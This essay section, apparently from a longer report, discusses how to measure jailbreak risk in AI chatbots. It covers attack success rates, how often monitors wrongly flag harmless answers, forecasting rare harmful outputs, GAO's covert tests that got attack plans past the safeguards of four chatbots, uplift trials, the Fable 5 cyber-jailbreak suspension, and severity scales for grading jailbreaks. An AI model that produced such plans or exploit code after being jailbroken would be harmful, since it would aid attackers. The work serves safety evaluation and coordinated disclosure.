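The share of attacks and the number of retries also change the result. In the table below, each attacker has one harmful request and stops after the first success. The last two columns differ in how the 5% success rate is spread across requests. In one, every request has a 5% chance of success on each try, while in the other, one request in ten has a 50% chance on each try and the rest have none.

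| Attackers per 100 million interactions | Succeed with one try | Succeed within ten tries, all requests alike | Succeed within ten tries, one request in ten vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 500 | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | about 400,000 | about 100,000 |

Retries multiply the number of successful attackers by two to eight, while the total number of attackers changes it by a factor of 10,000. The total is also harder for an outsider to find out.

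The attackers in a test may not resemble real ones. Franco's rates of 2.7% to 8.2% on three Claude models came from programs working through a fixed list of requests. A teenager pasting in an old jailbreak would probably succeed less often, and a criminal group with a working technique would succeed much more often.

### What developers publish about live traffic

Developers publish several figures from real use, but most don't count harmful answers. For example, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes harmless requests and leaves out attacks that the safeguards missed.

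OpenAI has said it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). A referral means that a user seemed dangerous, but ChatGPT may have refused all of that user's requests.

OpenAI came closer to giving a rate of harmful answers in real use in October 2025, when it published estimates for conversations about mental health. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a model update had cut unsatisfactory answers in several mental health areas by 65% to 80% in live traffic. The first figure describes users' messages rather than the model's answers, and the second is a relative change, so neither gives the share of answers that were harmful.

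Individual cases show that misuse happens. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions authorities' accounts of gunmen in Florida and Canada who used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic's disclosure in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. We can't calculate a rate of misuse from such cases because nobody knows how many others went undetected.

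Even a developer with full access to its own logs would find the rate hard to measure. In the first example, 500 harmful answers among 100 million interactions is five per million. Suppose an automated monitor catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones. Each day it would flag 450 harmful answers and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. Reading conversations at random would avoid the monitor's errors, but people would have to read about 600,000 interactions, many of them private, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

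### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Erik Jones and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, proposed a way around this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it will produce a specified bad output, instead of waiting for a bad answer to appear. The model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular output even if it is one in a billion. To estimate the chance of a broader kind of behaviour, they sample many answers to the same query.

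Jones and colleagues then look at the riskiest queries in the sample. A larger sample will usually contain a worse worst query, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests how quickly the worst should get worse. If p<sub>n</sub> is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the relationship in the tail is roughly

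$$\ln(-\ln p_n) \approx c - k \ln n,$$

where c and k come from fitting a straight line to the riskiest queries in the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by a constant factor. Here is an invented case in which the factor is 0.75:

| Number of queries | Typical chance of a bad output from the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
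| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures, but could forecast that a million queries would include one on which the model fails about once in 340 tries. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

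The forecast by Feng and colleagues extrapolates from few tries to many on a fixed list of queries, whereas this one extrapolates to queries that nobody has tested. It therefore assumes that the test queries resemble future ones. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic, which a developer can sample at random, but much less so for attackers, who deliberately search for the worst query and share it when they find it. A new jailbreak posted online could make one kind of query common overnight, and a line fitted to last month's queries wouldn't predict that.

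### Four covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get usable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It released the results on 18 November in a publication titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

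Every platform's safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The plans included methods and specific locations, and some also suggested when to attack. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News.

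*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details from the full document. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They first tried prepared prompts from standards bodies and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators then improvised based on the replies. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours without a result. GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, which is a weaker claim than saying the attack would succeed. GAO could not safely verify every step.

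These tests go further than most jailbreak tests, which end with a judge's verdict on the text. They are good evidence that a patient person without special access could get such plans from all four products in spring 2026. They support very little beyond that:

- GAO tested each platform once. Even if the four tests were a random sample of something larger, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate of only 40%.
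- GAO withheld which platform produced which plan, and no platform faced both scenarios, so the results can't rank the companies.
- The investigators set out to succeed and had hours to do it. Their results don't show how often real users try, or how many would give up after the first refusal.
- All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

OpenAI's reply shows how much the result depends on whether one counts single responses or whole tests. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. GAO counts the test that produced those responses as a success for the attacker. OpenAI's use of a different standard of harm may explain part of the gap. But an attacker can also assemble a plan over hours from answers that mostly look acceptable on their own, and a judge who sees one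 answer at a time would miss it.

GAO also notes that none of the information was new. In its view, the platforms added speed by putting the material together within hours instead of weeks or months. That is a claim about severity, and testing it would require a second team to do the same job without a chatbot.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much a model's help adds to what a person could do without it. An answer can contain harmful content and still provide no uplift, for instance if it repeats what is on the first page of a web search. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise red-team exercises because they usually end once harmful content appears, without testing whether anyone could use it, and seldom measure what the same person could have done with ordinary tools.

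They recommend experiments with at least three groups. In the first, people attempt a task with a search engine and other common tools. In the second, the AI attempts it alone. In the third, people work with the AI. The main measure is a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}.$$

Comparison with the AI-alone group shows whether people in the third group added anything to the model's work or merely passed it on. Participants can't build a real weapon, so researchers must use a safer proxy task and then show that performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous one. Showing this is difficult because nobody can run the dangerous task to check.

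Anthropic reported a trial of this kind in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Small groups of about eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, so U was about 2.5. Because the safeguards were off, the result describes how much the model could help a user of the product who had already completely jailbroken it.

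Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most uplift studies are too small. They want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying, for example a fivefold increase in the success rate (U = 5), because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If people succeed 5% of the time unaided and 25% of the time with the model, a standard calculation gives about 76 people per group. If the rates were 1% and 5%, the ratio would be the same but each group would need about 470. Trials that score plans on a scale can use fewer people than trials that record only success or failure, but with ten per group they will still miss many effects.

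The ratio U does not show the absolute size of an increase. It is 5 whether a model raises success from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, although the second increase is 100 times larger in percentage points. U is also infinite if nobody in the unaided group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a wholly new capability, but in a small trial it may be due to chance. If one of 20 aided people succeeds and none of 20 unaided people do, that single success had an even chance of falling in the aided group even if the model made no difference. Reporting both success rates with their margins of error would avoid both problems.

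An easier option is to grade the harmful text itself. Ma and colleagues scored how specific and harmful the outputs of 23 frontier models were, from 0 to 1. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 0.87 when helping with jailbreaks but 0.35 on copyright, and GLM-5.1 averaged 0.91 on financial scams but 0.47 on dehumanising content. A single attack success rate would not show these differences. However, the two automated scorers had a correlation of only 0.41, so a model's grade depends heavily on the scorer. The grades also don't account for what people could do without the model, so a detailed scam script gets a high score even if any competent fraudster could have written it.

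### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a major product went offline because of a disagreement about uplift. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Using their technique, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

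After learning of Amazon's report, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone. It disagreed with the order, describing the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

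On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. Other customers had been without the models for almost three weeks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing beyond what weaker models offered. In the company's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models named as having attempted the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 instead of jailbreaking Fable 5.

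This is the right comparison for judging uplift. It is strong evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers reported results only for the requests they tried, and the same technique might have worked on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in returning its product to the market. It didn't say how many attempts the weaker models needed or how much guidance they had.

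A more convincing test would use a set of vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If the jailbroken Fable 5 did no better than the weaker models, the technique would provide no uplift. If the jailbroken model came close to Mythos 5, the government's concern would have been justified, even though the examples in the report were trivial. Amazon's technique worked, but the two sides disagreed about how much it would help an attacker, and an attack success rate could not have settled that.

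### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to grade a jailbreak, and it drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four axes:

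| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Experts become significantly faster, with severe consequences if they misuse it |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or remains confidential | Already public |

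The attack success rate affects the score mainly through the third axis, since a technique that usually fails takes more effort to use. Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the technique has produced one exceptionally dangerous output. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

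Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have scored well above zero, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today scores CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Comparing a jailbreak with current tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but each release of a more capable model raises the baseline and makes jailbreaks of the next model look less severe. If several companies release equally dangerous models at about the same time, a jailbreak of any one of them might add little to what the others already offer, although attackers as a group would have gained a great deal.

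Adding the scores also combines how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker (capability gain and breadth) with how soon attackers are likely to use it (the other two axes). A technique that scores 2 on capability gain and 1 on discoverability gets the same total as one that scores 1 and 2, other things being equal, but a developer might want to respond to them differently. Engineers rate these separately for ordinary software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from both for scoring jailbreaks.

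In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's backing may help a common scale win adoption because its members include OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name as a partner for its own draft. A common scale would also let outsiders compare grades across companies, if the companies publish them.

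### Objections to developers grading themselves

A shared scale doesn't determine who applies it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique that led to Fable 5 being taken offline would presumably score zero for capability gain and be graded CJS-0. The rule against lowering a grade would not prevent this, because it applies only after someone has scored the axes, and capability gain was the point in dispute.

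Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers have a reason to score reported jailbreaks low. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack, so acknowledging a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Legal scholars have also warned that a written record of a known risk could help people sue. Most developers don't publish their rubrics, and a finding that one company treats as top severity might hardly interest another.

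Confidentiality agreements make the grades hard to challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants can't disclose their findings without permission. In Anthropic's programme, this restriction applies even after the jailbreak is fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

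Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open than its programme for weapons jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with the company, and report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains the difference, because weapons jailbreaks are at least as dangerous.

It makes sense to involve developers in the grading because they have the logs, can test a technique against versions of the model that outsiders never see, and need to act within hours if a jailbreak is serious. Outsiders also have a stake in the grade. A researcher who finds a jailbreak gets more attention, and often more money, if it counts as severe. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might benefit if independent assessors had a larger role. These incentives are a reason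 to get a second opinion on the grade, whether it first comes from a developer or an outsider.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest two ways to provide independent review of flaw reports. In the short term, developers would publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and set a deadline before publication. It would be based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, had already called for a similar centre on behalf of 34 researchers. They did so partly because people who find a flaw often tell only one developer when several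 have the same problem.

The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had reported for each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Those figures would give more information about severity than an attack success rate does. Estimating the number of harmful answers in live use would still require data that only the developers hold.
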